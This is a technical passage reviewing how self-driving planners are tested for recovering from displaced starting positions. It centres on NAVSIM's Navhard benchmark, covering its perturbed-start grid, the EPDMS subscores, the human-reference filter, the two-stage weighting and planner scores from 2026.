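Gao and colleagues instead give the planner a two-second lead-in, during which it receives images from a slow drive along the recorded route with the offset already applied. The planner then takes control. To check the method in the simulator HUGSIM, they compared drives that started shortly before a turn with drives from the beginning of the scene. The two had the same outcome in 10 of 12 cases with the lead-in, but in 7 to 9 without it. The sample is small, but when they repeated the check with all their planners, the outcomes matched in 316 of 363 cases.

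The same method failed a check in two other simulators. To pass, a late start had to agree with the full drive at least as often as two slightly different late starts agreed with each other. In AlpaSim, the late start agreed with the full drive in 26 of 30 cases (87%), below the required 92%. In Odyssey, it agreed in 9 of 12 cases, although two late starts agreed with each other in all 120. Consistent results from perturbed starts therefore don't prove that the car would do the same after driving to that point by itself.

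For views rendered in advance, Cao and colleagues give each start the heading and motion history of the nearest trajectory in a collection of human driving. They discard trajectories that differ from the original driver's by more than 1 metre per second in speed, 1 metre per second squared in acceleration or 20 degrees in heading. Their perturbed starts lie four seconds after the real view, partly because the car needs time to have reached the new place. The resulting history is physically possible, but it comes from a human who steered there on purpose, perhaps to pass a parked van, rather than from a planner that drifted there.

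A push during the drive keeps the car's motion history consistent if it acts through the controls. Gao and colleagues do this inside junctions by making the car follow a wrong plan for half a second. They also rotate the car on the spot there, which leaves its history inconsistent with its new heading.

Other road users also need a believable past and future. When Li and colleagues let the surrounding cars repeat their recorded movements, 195 of 656 drives ended in a collision that was not the planner's fault. Nearly all were rear-end collisions, in which a recorded car hit an ego vehicle that was no longer where the human driver had been. With traffic that brakes for the ego vehicle, the number fell to 9. Cao and colleagues' other reason for the four-second gap is that it lets the traffic react to the ego vehicle's new position.

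### Starts that are possible and likely

A test should leave out starts from which no driver could recover. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) defines two sets of states that help identify them. A planner's feasible set contains every state from which the planner stays safe forever. Its recoverable set contains the states from which the planner would eventually fail, but from which some other way of driving leads safely back to the feasible set. The starts to leave out are the states in neither set.

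The feasible and recoverable sets both depend on the planner, so neither is suitable for choosing test starts. Keeping only the feasible set would remove exactly the starts that the planner fails. The recoverable set is also too narrow. In a motorway example by Guan and Li, a car at some positions on a slip road can stay safe but cannot return to the states the planner can handle. A fair test would keep every start from which at least one driver could stay safe, even if the planner under test could not.

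Cao and colleagues remove starts that break rules on collisions, the drivable area, driving direction or traffic lights. But a start can break no rule and still be hopeless. A car that travels at speed $v$ at an angle $\theta$ to the road, and turns with sideways acceleration $a$, moves a further

$$d = \frac{v^2}{a}(1-\cos\theta)$$

towards the edge before it is parallel to the road again. At 15 metres per second and 20 degrees, $d$ is 1.7 metres even with $a$ at 8 metres per second squared, which is close to the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road. If the kerb is one metre away, no driver can avoid it. At 5 degrees the car needs only 11 centimetres.

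The most important starts to test are those that planners actually reach. When four planners drove in closed loop in AETHER, 78% of their steps stayed within the trusted limits, and the heading limit excluded more steps than the sideways limit. When Gao and colleagues held a wrong plan for half a second, the car turned by 3 to 6 degrees but moved at most 10 centimetres sideways. So a planning error can change the car's heading well before it noticeably changes its position, and a test that only shifts cars sideways would miss it.

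An engineer could record where a planner drifts and start it there, but then each planner would face a different test. Pseudo-simulation compromises by using the same starts for every planner and giving more weight to those near where that planner's first plan ends.

### When has the car recovered?

The recorded human drive is a poor target for a displaced car. *Lao Siji* (2026), a study of adapting a lane-keeping planner to closed-loop driving, explains that once the planner leaves the human's states, the recording describes a different position, time and phase of the traffic. Its training method takes only the sideways position within the lane from the recording. A recovery test can do the same and measure the car against its lane.

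Kieto proposes a protocol of this kind for CARLA. It has not been run, so there are no results yet. Each test begins at a point on the lane centre with position $(x_0, y_0)$ and lane direction $\psi_0$, and the car starts at

$$(x,\,y,\,\psi) = (x_0 - \Delta y\sin\psi_0,\; y_0 + \Delta y\cos\psi_0,\; \psi_0 + \Delta\psi)$$

This moves the car $\Delta y$ metres at a right angle to the lane and turns it by $\Delta\psi$. The sideways offsets are 1, 2 and 3 metres to either side, and the heading offsets are 0, 15 and 30 degrees either way, which makes 30 starts at each point. The planner succeeds if, within five seconds and without a collision, it brings the car to less than 0.5 metres from the lane centre and less than 5 degrees from the lane direction, and keeps it there for one second. The results would be a recovery rate and a time to recover for each offset, so a reader could see at which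 offsets the planner starts to fail.

The one-second hold is meant to exclude a car that is only crossing the lane centre, but it can fail to. At 8 metres per second, the target speed in Kieto's training data, a car angled just under 5 degrees to the lane drifts sideways at about 0.7 metres per second. It takes 1.4 seconds to cross the one-metre band, so it would count as recovered while still drifting towards the far side.

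The most extreme starts also need a feasibility check. A car at that speed, 3 metres off the path and pointing 30 degrees away from it, travels another 2.1 metres outwards even with firm steering ($a = 4$). It could be back within the limits after a little over three seconds, but on a street with 3.5-metre lanes it would first go well past the kerb on one side or almost all the way across the oncoming lane on the other. The recovery rate would then depend partly on whether obstacles such as lamp posts were in the way.

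In the evidence so far, Kieto's own planner sometimes left the road and steered back. Its training data contained no recovery demonstrations, only starts offset by up to 0.25 metres and 3 degrees, which are respectively a twelfth and a tenth of the largest proposed offsets. However, the planner is partly privileged because it receives the lane centre's true position relative to the car, so the same test would be harder for a purely camera-based planner.

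### Recovering from a skid

Recovery can also mean regaining control after the tyres lose their grip, which is a different problem. In a skid, the car points one way and travels another, and ordinary steering may not bring it back. In all the tests above, the car goes where the planner steers it, and the difficulty is noticing the deviation and choosing a path back.

Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026), in *Race to Recovery*, tested controllers for this situation from a grid of 294 simulated starts. The grid combines seven sideslip angles (the angle between where the car points and where it travels), seven rates of rotation, two speeds and three heading errors. It reaches sideslip of 80 degrees and rotation of two full turns per second. They widened it until no controller could recover from the corners. The recovery rate therefore depends on where the grid ends and is useful only for comparing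 controllers.

Their definition of recovery has seven limits, including 4 degrees of sideslip, 10 degrees per second of rotation and 5 degrees of heading error. The car may be anywhere within its lane, because the aim is stable motion, not a return to the centre. A controller that had first learned to race by drifting, and then to recover, succeeded from 109 starts, compared with 38 for Stanley, a standard path-tracking controller. On a real one-tenth-scale car, the learned controller recovered in half of its 30 runs from the hardest of three starts, and Stanley recovered in none. Both controllers received data on the car's motion from external tracking cameras, so the experiment did not test whether a planner can recognise from its own images that it is off course.

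The study shows that average recovery times can mislead when controllers recover from different sets of starts. Over all successful runs in simulation, the learned controller averaged 0.74 seconds and Stanley 0.79. But the learned controller's average includes many hard starts from which Stanley never recovered. On the starts that Stanley could handle, the learned controller took 0.35 seconds, less than half Stanley's average.

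## How does Navhard build and score its perturbed starts?

Navhard, the public test split of NAVSIM v2, tests recovery in ordinary driving rather than from a skid. It uses Cao and colleagues' pseudo-simulation method, in which the planner makes one plan from a real view, then one from each of several views rendered in advance. Dauner and colleagues' code repository has included this two-stage test since version 2.0 (February 2025).

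Navhard has 450 real scenes. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues took them from OpenScene, a reduced version of the nuPlan data with 120 hours of city driving at two frames per second (*Supplementary Material for Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*). They combined selection by hand with a search for scenes in which leading planners failed. The scenes include dense traffic and turns across oncoming cars. Because they were chosen to be hard, a Navhard score of 50 out of 100 doesn't mean that a planner would fail half the time on ordinary roads.

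### Stage 1: one plan from a real view

In Stage 1, the planner makes a four-second plan from a recorded view, and the controller turns it into steering and acceleration. A kinematic bicycle model then computes the car's motion in steps of a tenth of a second. The model replaces the four wheels with one at the front and one at the rear, and assumes that neither slips sideways:

$$\dot{x} = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot{y} = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot{\theta} = \frac{v}{L}\tan\delta$$

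Here $x$ and $y$ are the car's position, $v$ its speed, $\theta$ its heading, $L$ the distance between the axles and $\delta$ the angle of the front wheel. If $L$ is 2.7 metres and the car is moving at 10 metres per second, a steering angle of two degrees turns it by about 7 degrees per second.

The planner can't revise its plan during the four seconds. The simulation produces an endpoint, where the simulated car finishes, and a score for the plan. The endpoint can differ a little from the last pose in the plan because no controller follows a plan perfectly.

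According to Cao and colleagues, other vehicles react to the ego vehicle during this simulation by following the Intelligent Driver Model, while pedestrians and everything else repeat their recorded movements. *The Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS)*, an older documentation page in NAVSIM's official repository, instead describes recorded traffic in Stage 1 and reactive traffic only in Stage 2. The difference matters most for a planner that drives more slowly than the human did, because a recorded car may run into it from behind. The score does not count such collisions against the ego vehicle, so the effect on the result should be limited.

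### Where the perturbed starts come from

Stage 2 begins at places the car might have reached four seconds later. Cao and colleagues place these starts around the human driver's position after four seconds, because they prepare them before testing any planner and so can't use the planner's own endpoint. They sample positions every half metre across the road, up to two metres on each side, which makes nine positions including the human's own. They also sample every five metres along the road, from the shortest distance in which the car could stop to the farthest point it could reach, assuming it brakes or accelerates at 4 metres per second squared.

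For a car that begins at speed $v$ and can stop within the four seconds, the two limits are

$$d_{\min} = \frac{v^2}{2 \times 4}, \qquad d_{\max} = 4v + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 4 \times 4^2$$

At 10 metres per second, that is 12.5 metres and 72 metres. If the human driver held that speed, their endpoint is at 40 metres and the grid has twelve rows, from 15 to 70 metres. Each row has nine positions, so there are 108 possible starts.

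Only a small part of such a grid ends up in the benchmark. The average scene has 12 starts, and even high-speed scenes have at most about 20. Each start needs a human trajectory from another recording to supply its heading and motion history. Few drivers accelerate at 4 metres per second squared for four seconds, so many of the farthest positions probably have no match. Cao and colleagues then remove any start that already breaks a rule on collisions, the drivable area, driving direction or traffic lights. If fewer than five starts remain, they drop the scene.

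The rule checks also affect which offsets remain in the benchmark. Suppose the human driver was in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane. A 1.9-metre-wide car placed two metres to the right extends 1.2 metres past the lane marking. If a kerb runs along the marking, the checks remove this start and any other that puts a corner of the car over the kerb. Navhard therefore tests large offsets mainly where another lane or a wide shoulder gives the planner room to correct them, and tests mostly small offsets on narrow streets.

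The documentation page again gives a slightly different method, in which the starts come from simulations of several three-second plans. In both versions, the starts are fixed in advance and are the same for every planner.

During Stage 2, other vehicles react to the displaced ego vehicle only by changing speed. They keep strictly to the centre of their lanes, which Cao and colleagues list as a limitation. If the ego vehicle starts astride a lane marking, a vehicle behind it may brake but will not steer around it as a human driver might.

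### Rendering the views

Cao and colleagues render the camera images for each start with a modified form of Multi-Traversal Gaussian Splatting, a method that reconstructs a street from several drives along it. They made it work with a single drive because only part of the data covers the same street more than once.

For each scene, Cao and colleagues collect images from all cameras, ten times per second, from four seconds before the real view to eight seconds after it. If the car covered less than 50 metres in that time, they use the images from a 50-metre stretch of road instead. They work out each camera's position from laser scans and from points that appear in several images, and keep correcting it while they fit the scene. They reconstruct moving objects separately so that they can put them in new places. To place the ego vehicle and the others at a new start, they estimate the slope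 of the road from the nearest point on each vehicle's original path. They then render the view from all eight cameras and add back the distortion of the real lenses.

Several checks keep poor reconstructions out of Navhard. Before the fitting, the researchers remove scenes with low sun shining into the lens, water drops on the camera or wet, reflective roads. Navhard therefore gives little information about how a planner recovers in rain or against a low sun, when lane markings are hardest to see. After the fitting, the researchers discard scenes that fall short on either of two measures of image quality. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares images pixel by pixel, must be at least 27. LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to a person, must be at most 0.22. The researchers also look through the rendered starts and remove those with severe faults.

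To compare rendering methods, Cao and colleagues reconstructed eight scenes from every other image and rendered the images in between. Their method reached an LPIPS of 0.253, compared with 0.354 for an earlier method called Street Gaussians and 0.322 for their own method without corrections to the camera positions. All these images lie on the recorded path. A view from two metres to the side can't be tested this way because there is no real photograph to compare it with.

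They tested the shifted views indirectly, through the planner LTF, which also draws a map of the road, the pavements and the vehicles around it. This map's overlap with the true one was 46.0% on real images, 37.6% on rendered copies of the same views and 36.9% on the perturbed starts. Nearly all of the loss comes from rendering rather than from the new viewpoint. Rendering hardly changed LTF's planning score either, as the previous section explained. This is good evidence that the images are usable, but it comes from a single planner that uses only the forward-facing cameras. A planner that relies on fine texture or on the side cameras could be more sensitive.

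### The score for one plan

Every plan in both stages receives an Extended Predictive Driver Model Score, or EPDMS, between 0 and 1. Cao and colleagues define it by nine checks, called subscores:

$$\text{EPDMS} = NC' \cdot DAC' \cdot DDC' \cdot TLC' \cdot \frac{5\,TTC' + 5\,EP' + 2\,LK' + 2\,HC' + 2\,EC'}{16}$$

The prime on each subscore means that the human-reference filter, which can override a failed check, has been applied. The four subscores in front of the fraction have no weights, and if any of them is zero, the whole score is zero.

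| Subscore | Weight | Values | Condition for full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision (NC) | multiplies | 0, ½, 1 | The car causes no collision |
| Drivable area compliance (DAC) | multiplies | 0, 1 | The car stays on lanes, junctions and parking areas |
| Driving direction compliance (DDC) | multiplies | 0, ½, 1 | The car covers less than 2 m in oncoming lanes within any one second |
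| Traffic light compliance (TLC) | multiplies | 0, 1 | No corner of the car enters an area closed by a red light |
| Time to collision (TTC) | 5 | 0, 1 | The car keeps a safety margin in time to every obstacle |
| Ego progress (EP) | 5 | 0 to 1 | The car gets as far along the route as a reference planner safely could |
| Lane keeping (LK) | 2 | 0, 1 | The car is never more than 0.5 m from the lane centre for over 2 seconds |
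| History comfort (HC) | 2 | 0, 1 | Acceleration, jerk and turning stay within limits, including at the join between past motion and plan |
| Extended comfort (EC) | 2 | 0, 1 | Plans from two neighbouring moments agree closely |

The first version of NAVSIM had only five of these: collisions, drivable area, time to collision, progress and a simpler comfort check. *Hydra-MDP++* (2025), which describes a planner trained to predict such subscores, added traffic lights, lane keeping and extended comfort. Cao and colleagues rebuilt these checks from the paper's description because the original code wasn't public, and changed some of them. For example, a car in *Hydra-MDP++* fails lane keeping as soon as it is too far from the centre, but Navhard allows two seconds so that a normal lane change doesn't count as a failure. Both works call their score EPDMS, although the weights and some rules differ.

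*EPDMS Metrics* describes a version of the score for Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, and includes rules that the short definitions leave out. The ego vehicle is at fault if its front hits something, if it hits a stationary object, or if it collides sideways while straddling lanes or off the road. It isn't at fault if it was standing still or if another vehicle hit it from behind. A collision with another road user scores 0, and one with a fixed object scores ½. The time-to-collision check projects the ego vehicle forward at its current velocity by 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 seconds and looks for overlap with the future positions of other road users. Autoware adapted some of the rules to its own maps, so its version can differ from the original in details.

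The driving-direction check depends on speed. A car in an oncoming lane at 10 metres per second covers six metres in 0.6 seconds and scores zero. At 4 metres per second it scores ½ even if it stays there for the whole plan, and below 2 metres per second it gets full marks. Neither this check nor the lane-keeping check applies at junctions, because turning cars legitimately cross other lanes there.

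Of the nine checks, lane keeping is the one that most directly tests whether a displaced car returns to its lane. It makes up only 2 of the 16 points. Suppose a car starts one metre left of the lane centre, on a road with room to spare. One planner drives parallel to the lane for all four seconds and never comes back. It fails lane keeping, but if it makes 90% of the possible progress and passes every other check, its score is

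$$\frac{5 \times 1 + 5 \times 0.9 + 0 + 2 + 2}{16} = 0.84$$

Another planner steers back at once, but so abruptly that it fails both comfort checks. With the same progress, it scores (5 + 4.5 + 2)/16 = 0.72, which is lower than the score of the planner that didn't recover.

A planner can avoid this trade-off, because returning in time doesn't require harsh steering. A car that starts parallel to the lane and one metre off the centre needs a steady sideways acceleration of only 0.25 metres per second squared to get to half a metre off within two seconds. From two metres off, it needs 0.75. Both are well below the comfort limit of 4.89 in Autoware's documentation. Still, a high Stage 2 score mainly shows that the planner's path was safe and made progress, so readers need the lane-keeping subscore to tell whether the car went back to its lane.

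### When the human driver failed too

The human-reference filter compares the planner with the person who drove the recorded car. For any subscore $m$, Cao and colleagues define it as

$$m' = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m(\text{human}) = 0 \\ m(\text{planner}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The filter corrects for mistakes in the data. In one scene, a truck hides the signal for a right turn, and the dataset wrongly marks the light as red. The human driver turned on green but appears to have run a red light. Without the filter, any planner that turned correctly would score zero. The filter also avoids penalizing sensible driving that breaks a formal rule, such as entering the oncoming lane to get round an obstacle. In another scene, the human driver makes a narrow turn close to a stationary car. The pass is safe, but the time to collision briefly drops below the limit.

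The filter is coarse in two ways. First, it applies only when the human scores exactly zero. If the human driver covers five metres in the oncoming lane within one second, the human's subscore is ½, the filter stays off, and a planner that covers six metres gets zero. If the human covers seven metres, every planner gets full marks for driving direction. Second, the filter waives a check for the whole four seconds, even if the planner failed it for a different reason than the human did. If the human scores zero for driving around a parked van, a planner that drifts into oncoming traffic well before the van still gets full marks for driving direction. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can hide real failures, since human driving is not always safe.

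It is unclear what the filter could do in Stage 2. The paper applies the same formula to the perturbed starts, and the supplement and documentation page each define the filter once, with no separate rule for them. But no human drove from those starts, such as a point 1.5 metres to the left of the recorded path. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which examines NAVSIM's scoring code, notes that the rendered frames have no recorded human trajectory. Without one, there is no human failure to trigger the filter, so the planner's own result presumably stands. Autoware's version explicitly applies the filter only if a human score is available, but it has no second stage, so it doesn't settle how Navhard's code behaves.

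If the filter has no effect in Stage 2, the same behaviour can score differently in the two stages. For example, the human driver may have passed a van blocking the lane by driving on the wrong side of the road. A planner that does the same gets full marks for driving direction in Stage 1, but ½ or zero in Stage 2 if it starts behind the van. Part of any drop in score between the stages may come from stricter marking rather than the perturbed start.

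### Combining the two stages

A scene now has one Stage 1 score, $s_1$, and a score $s_2^i$ for each perturbed start $i$. Cao and colleagues give more weight to the starts near the endpoint $\hat{x}$ that the planner reached in Stage 1:

$$w^i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x^i - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \hat{w}^i = \frac{w^i}{\sum_j w^j}, \qquad s_{\text{combined}} = s_1 \sum_i \hat{w}^i s_2^i$$

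Here $x^i$ is the position of start $i$, and the variance $\sigma^2$ is 0.1. Dividing by the sum makes the weights of each scene add up to 1. The formula gives no unit for the distance, but it is probably metres, because the distance is calculated from the $x$ and $y$ coordinates of the two points and the grid of starts is in metres. $\sigma$ would then be about 32 centimetres.

For example, a scene might have three starts in a row across the road. The planner's endpoint lies in the same row, 20 centimetres from the first start and 30 from the second, between the two. The third start is 50 centimetres beyond the second, so it is 80 centimetres from the endpoint. The planner drives well from the first start, gets half marks from the second and leaves the road when it starts from the third.

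| Distance from endpoint | $w^i$ | Share of the weight | Stage 2 score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 0.819 | 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.492 |
| 0.3 m | 0.638 | 0.43 | 0.5 | 0.213 |
| 0.8 m | 0.041 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to a Stage 2 score of 0.705. If the Stage 1 score is 0.8, the scene scores 0.8 × 0.705 = 0.56. A plain average of the three Stage 2 scores would have given 0.47, and the scene would have scored 0.37. Leaving the road from the third start barely lowers the planner's score, since even a perfect plan there would have raised the Stage 2 score by less than 0.03.

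Navhard multiplies the scores from the two stages, so a zero in either one gives the whole scene a zero. A planner that leaves the road in Stage 1, for example, gets zero however well it recovers from the perturbed starts. Cao and colleagues argue that because most subscores are either 0 or 1, a collision in one half of an eight-second drive should count against the whole drive. They chose multiplication over the other methods they tried because it agreed best with closed-loop driving.

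The product also hides whether a planner is weak at normal driving or at recovery. A planner that scores 0.9 in Stage 1 and 0.5 in Stage 2 gets 0.45, the same as one that scores 0.5 and 0.9, even though the first drives well only from the human's position and the second only from the perturbed starts. Readers need the separate Stage 2 results to judge recovery.

### The nearest starts decide

The weights fall off so quickly that the planner's score usually depends on only two to four starts, although a scene may have 12 rendered starts. If the endpoint coincides with a start in the middle of a complete row, that start gets 63% of the weight and its two neighbours, half a metre away, get 18% each. All the others together get less than 1%. A start in the next row, five metres ahead, has a raw weight of $e^{-125}$, which is effectively zero.

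The narrow weighting suits the test because it scores a planner mostly on starts near where its own driving would take it. For a planner that drives close to the human path, those are starts near that path, and for one that tends to drift left, they are starts on the left. With a plain average, a cautious planner would lose points for failing to recover from two metres off the path, even though it might never drift that far.

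The weighting works less well along the road, where the rows are five metres apart. Suppose the endpoint is 2.4 metres past one row and 2.6 metres short of the next, with a start directly in line in each. The nearer start gets 99.3% of the weight. If the planner drives slightly faster and finishes 20 centimetres further on, the other start gets 99.3% instead. So two planners with almost the same Stage 1 plan can have their recovery tested from places five metres apart, possibly with different traffic around them. Much of this should average out over 450 scenes, but the score for any single scene can jump.

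The distance measures only position. Each Stage 2 start takes its heading and speed from the matched human trajectory, and these can differ from the planner's heading and speed at the end of Stage 1. For example, a planner might finish Stage 1 turning sharply to the right, close to a start where the car points straight ahead. That start would get a high weight even though it is easier than the planner's actual situation. This matters because closed-loop drives have shown that a planning error often turns the car before it moves it far sideways.

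Normalising the weights can also give one start nearly all the weight even when it is far from the planner's endpoint. Suppose a planner finishes four metres to the left of the human driver, and the outermost starts on that side are at 1.5 and 2 metres. These starts are 2.5 and 2 metres from the endpoint, so their raw weights are tiny, about $3 \times 10^{-14}$ and $2 \times 10^{-9}$. After division by their sum, the start at 2 metres gets more than 99.99% of the weight. The recovery score is therefore based almost entirely on a car that has drifted two metres, although the planner drifted four.

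Cao and colleagues intend the weighting to protect planners from penalties for unlikely futures, but it does so only when a more likely start is available. Gaps in the grid are common because most positions never become starts, and a large error in Stage 1 can take the car past the edge of the grid. In such cases, Stage 1 lowers the score only if the plan also broke a rule or made less progress. Without normalisation, however, a scene with few starts would score lower than one with many, whatever the planner did. A benchmark could keep the normalised weights and also report the distance to the nearest start, so that readers could see how often the starts were far from where the planner ended up.

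### Size and cost

Navhard has 450 real views and 5,462 rendered starts, so a full test takes 5,912 planner calls, or about 13 per scene. Each closed-loop drive in nuPlan takes 80 calls, so the same number of scenes would take 36,000, about six times as many. The difference is smaller in the subset of 244 Navhard scenes on which Cao and colleagues compared their scores with nuPlan. Those scenes have 4,164 rendered starts, or about 17 each. Including the real view, each scene takes about 18 calls, so nuPlan takes a little over four times as many.

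Reconstructing each scene takes one to two hours, so 450 scenes take 450 to 900 hours of computing, not counting those that fail the quality checks. The organisers do this once, and every later test reuses the images. A team that enters the public leaderboard runs its planner on its own computers and uploads only the plans, which the server scores. Closed-loop leaderboards require teams to submit the planner itself.

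## How much do planners lose on Navhard's perturbed starts?

In March 2026, the best camera-based planner on the public Navhard leaderboard scored 54.5 out of 100. A car that simply held its speed and direction scored 11.4. Cao and colleagues give the following scores in the current version of their paper:

| Planner | Navhard score |
|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 11.4 |
| Ego-history MLP | 14.1 |
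| LTF | 25.1 |
| LTFv6 | 31.9 |
| NavFormer | 34.1 |
| RAP | 39.6 |
| ZTRS | 48.1 |
| GuideFlow | 51.5 |
| SimScale | 53.2 |
| DrivoR | 54.5 |
| PDM-Closed | 56.6 |

The ego-history MLP is a small network that receives the car's recent motion but no images. LTF (Latent TransFuser), a common baseline, uses only the forward-facing cameras. NavFormer, which Cao and colleagues designed for Navhard, uses cameras all around the car. PDM-Closed gets the true map and object positions, so it has an advantage over the others.

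The totals are low partly because Navhard multiplies the scores of its two stages. A planner that scored 74 in each stage would have a total of about 55, so DrivoR's 54.5 doesn't mean it fails almost half the time.

### Scores from the second half of 2026

Several research groups have since published Navhard scores for new camera-based planners. *SimWAM* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) and *SV-WAM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) train a planner together with a network that predicts future video. *ActWorld-JEPA* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) predicts how the scene would develop under each candidate plan before choosing one. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains planners to process images more like a large vision network does, a method called ViRA. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar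 and colleagues, 2026) leaves an existing planner, Drive-JEPA, unchanged and adds components around it. It also lists a score for DriveZero, another planner from this period.

The table compares these planners' Navhard scores with their scores on navtest, NAVSIM's standard test split, which has 12,146 real views and no perturbed starts.

| Planner | Published | navtest | Navhard |
|---|---|---|---|
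| SimWAM | August 2026 | 90.2 | 37.6 |
| SV-WAM | September 2026 | 91.0 | 36.1 |
| DriveZero | September 2026 | not listed | 51.5 |
| RAP variant with ViRA | October 2026 | 83.7 | 49.2 |
| ActWorld-JEPA | November 2026 | 91.6 | 42.7 |
| Drive-JEPA with added components | November 2026 | 88.2 | 52.2 |

None of these planners reaches PDM-Closed's score of 56.6. The closest camera-based score that Jain and colleagues list is 56.3, for TOAD (June 2026).

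A high navtest score is a poor predictor of performance on Navhard. Differences between software versions can shift scores by several points, so comparisons within one study are safer. Zhang and colleagues applied ViRA to DiffusionDrive and to their variant of RAP. DiffusionDrive scored eight points higher than the RAP variant on navtest's ordinary scenes (91.9 against 83.7) but 13 points lower on Navhard (35.8 against 49.2).

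Small differences in Navhard scores are unreliable because the benchmark's 450 real views form only 225 scene groups. Jain and colleagues resampled these groups to estimate the uncertainty of their results. One change to Drive-JEPA raised its score by 2.4 points, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 4.7. DrivoR's 1.3-point lead over SimScale on the leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that DrivoR is better.

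### Where the points go

Jain and colleagues report that the unmodified Drive-JEPA scores 87.9 on navtest's ordinary scenes but 41.2 on Navhard. It scores 78.4 in Navhard's Stage 1, where the views are still real but the scenes are harder, and 52.8 in Stage 2. Its plan fails at least one of the checks on collisions, drivable area, driving direction and traffic lights in 8.7% of Stage 1 views and 28.6% of Stage 2 views.

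Many of these failures come from choosing the wrong plan. Drive-JEPA proposes 32 paths and picks the one it rates highest. Jain and colleagues added 256 standard paths and a new network to choose among all the candidate paths, without retraining the planner. The Stage 2 score rose from 52.8 to 62.2 and the failure rate fell to 18.0%, but the Stage 1 score rose by only 2.2 points. So for many perturbed starts a better path was available, either among Drive-JEPA's own proposals or in the standard set.

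The subscores show which kinds of mistakes become more common. In each cell of the next table, the first number is for Stage 1 and the second for Stage 2.

| Subscore | Constant velocity | LTF | ZTRS | DrivoR | PDM-Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 88.8 → 83.2 | 96.2 → 77.7 | 98.8 → 91.1 | 99.1 → 92.3 | 94.4 → 90.5 |
| Drivable area | 42.8 → 59.1 | 79.5 → 70.2 | 97.5 → 90.4 | 98.2 → 91.6 | 98.8 → 90.6 |
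| Driving direction | 70.6 → 76.5 | 99.1 → 84.2 | 100 → 95.7 | 99.3 → 97.3 | 100 → 95.4 |
| Progress | 77.5 → 71.3 | 84.1 → 85.1 | 66.6 → 63.5 | 75.4 → 75.7 | 100 → 100 |
| Lane keeping | 78.6 → 47.9 | 94.2 → 45.4 | 96.2 → 60.4 | 94.8 → 56.0 | 99.3 → 74.2 |
| Extended comfort | 60.4 → 61.9 | 79.1 → 75.9 | 44.0 → 66.0 | 70.2 → 44.7 | 36.0 → 29.7 |

The values in the table come from Cao and colleagues, except PDM-Closed's Stage 2 values for collisions and lane keeping, which come from Zhang and colleagues. All but one of Zhang and colleagues' other figures for this planner match those of Cao and colleagues.

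LTF's collision subscore falls by 18.5 points between the stages, compared with 6.8 for DrivoR. These drops greatly affect the overall score because a collision with another road user reduces a plan's score to zero. LTF's lane-keeping subscore falls further, by 48.8 points, but failing the lane-keeping check takes at most 12.5 points from a plan that passes every other check.

Lane keeping is still the most informative subscore about recovery. LTF has cameras and a trained network, but in Stage 2 it scores slightly worse on lane keeping than the constant-velocity car, which never corrects its course. That car can pass if it starts within half a metre of the lane centre, if its starting direction takes it back towards the centre, or if it is at a junction, where the check doesn't apply. The comparison is inexact because Stage 2 gives the most weight to starts near each planner's own Stage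 1 endpoint, and the two planners' endpoints differ.

DrivoR does better. If the constant-velocity car's 47.9 represents no correction and PDM-Closed's 74.2 represents correction with perfect knowledge of the lane, DrivoR's 56.0 is about a third of the way from the first score to the second, and ZTRS's 60.4 is about halfway. PDM-Closed still fails the check in a quarter of its Stage 2 plans. Some of these failures may be by design, since ten of its 15 candidate plans run one metre to the side of the lane centre.

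### Caution and progress

ZTRS has nearly twice LTF's total score but makes much less progress. In Stage 2, its progress subscore is 63.5, compared with LTF's 85.1. On a plan that passes every other check, this gap lowers the score by about 7 points. However, ZTRS leaves the drivable area in about 10% of its Stage 2 plans, compared with 30% for LTF, possibly because it is more cautious. Any plan that leaves the drivable area scores zero.

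The two planners differ in many other ways, so their scores alone don't show that caution prevents failures. Jain and colleagues tested this more directly. In their full system, a vision-language model estimates how far the road ahead is clear, and the system shortens any plan that goes more than three metres beyond that point. This reduced the Stage 2 failure rate from 18.1% to 16.9%. With estimates from unrelated scenes, the failure rate was 17.5%, still slightly lower than without any limit. Jain and colleagues suggest that stopping earlier helps in scenes where the planner would otherwise fail, whether or not the estimate is right.

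Stopping early can also lower a planner's score. The limit lowered the navtest score by 2.0 points and raised the Navhard total by only 0.3, which is within the noise. On navtest, the score rose by 3.7 points in the scenes where Drive-JEPA had failed one of the four main checks and fell by 2.1 in the rest. Such failures occur in about 3% of navtest scenes but in about 29% of Navhard's rendered views, so a cautious planner has much more to gain on Navhard.

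Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026), in *Driving on Registers*, found a similar trade-off while developing DrivoR. When they trained it to consider plans that go further than the human driver did, its score rose from 90.0 to 90.6 on ordinary validation scenes but fell from 39.4 to 37.8 on a practice version of Navhard. They attribute the drop to perturbed starts requiring more cautious driving. The practice version has only seven scenes, so this result is weak evidence by itself.

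A planner can also become safer and score higher on Navhard without making less progress. After DrivoR trained on additional simulated scenes, its Stage 2 progress rose from 70.0 to 75.7, its collision subscore from 90.2 to 92.3 and its drivable-area subscore from 88.4 to 91.6. Its total score rose from 48.3 to 54.6.

PDM-Closed gets a perfect 100 for progress because it is in effect compared with itself, so the score doesn't mean that it drives ideally. According to Kirby and colleagues, the first version of NAVSIM measures progress against a PDM planner with complete information about the scene, and Wang and colleagues describe the reference in version 2 as privileged too. The human driver gets only 87.4 for progress on navtest, according to Zhao and colleagues.

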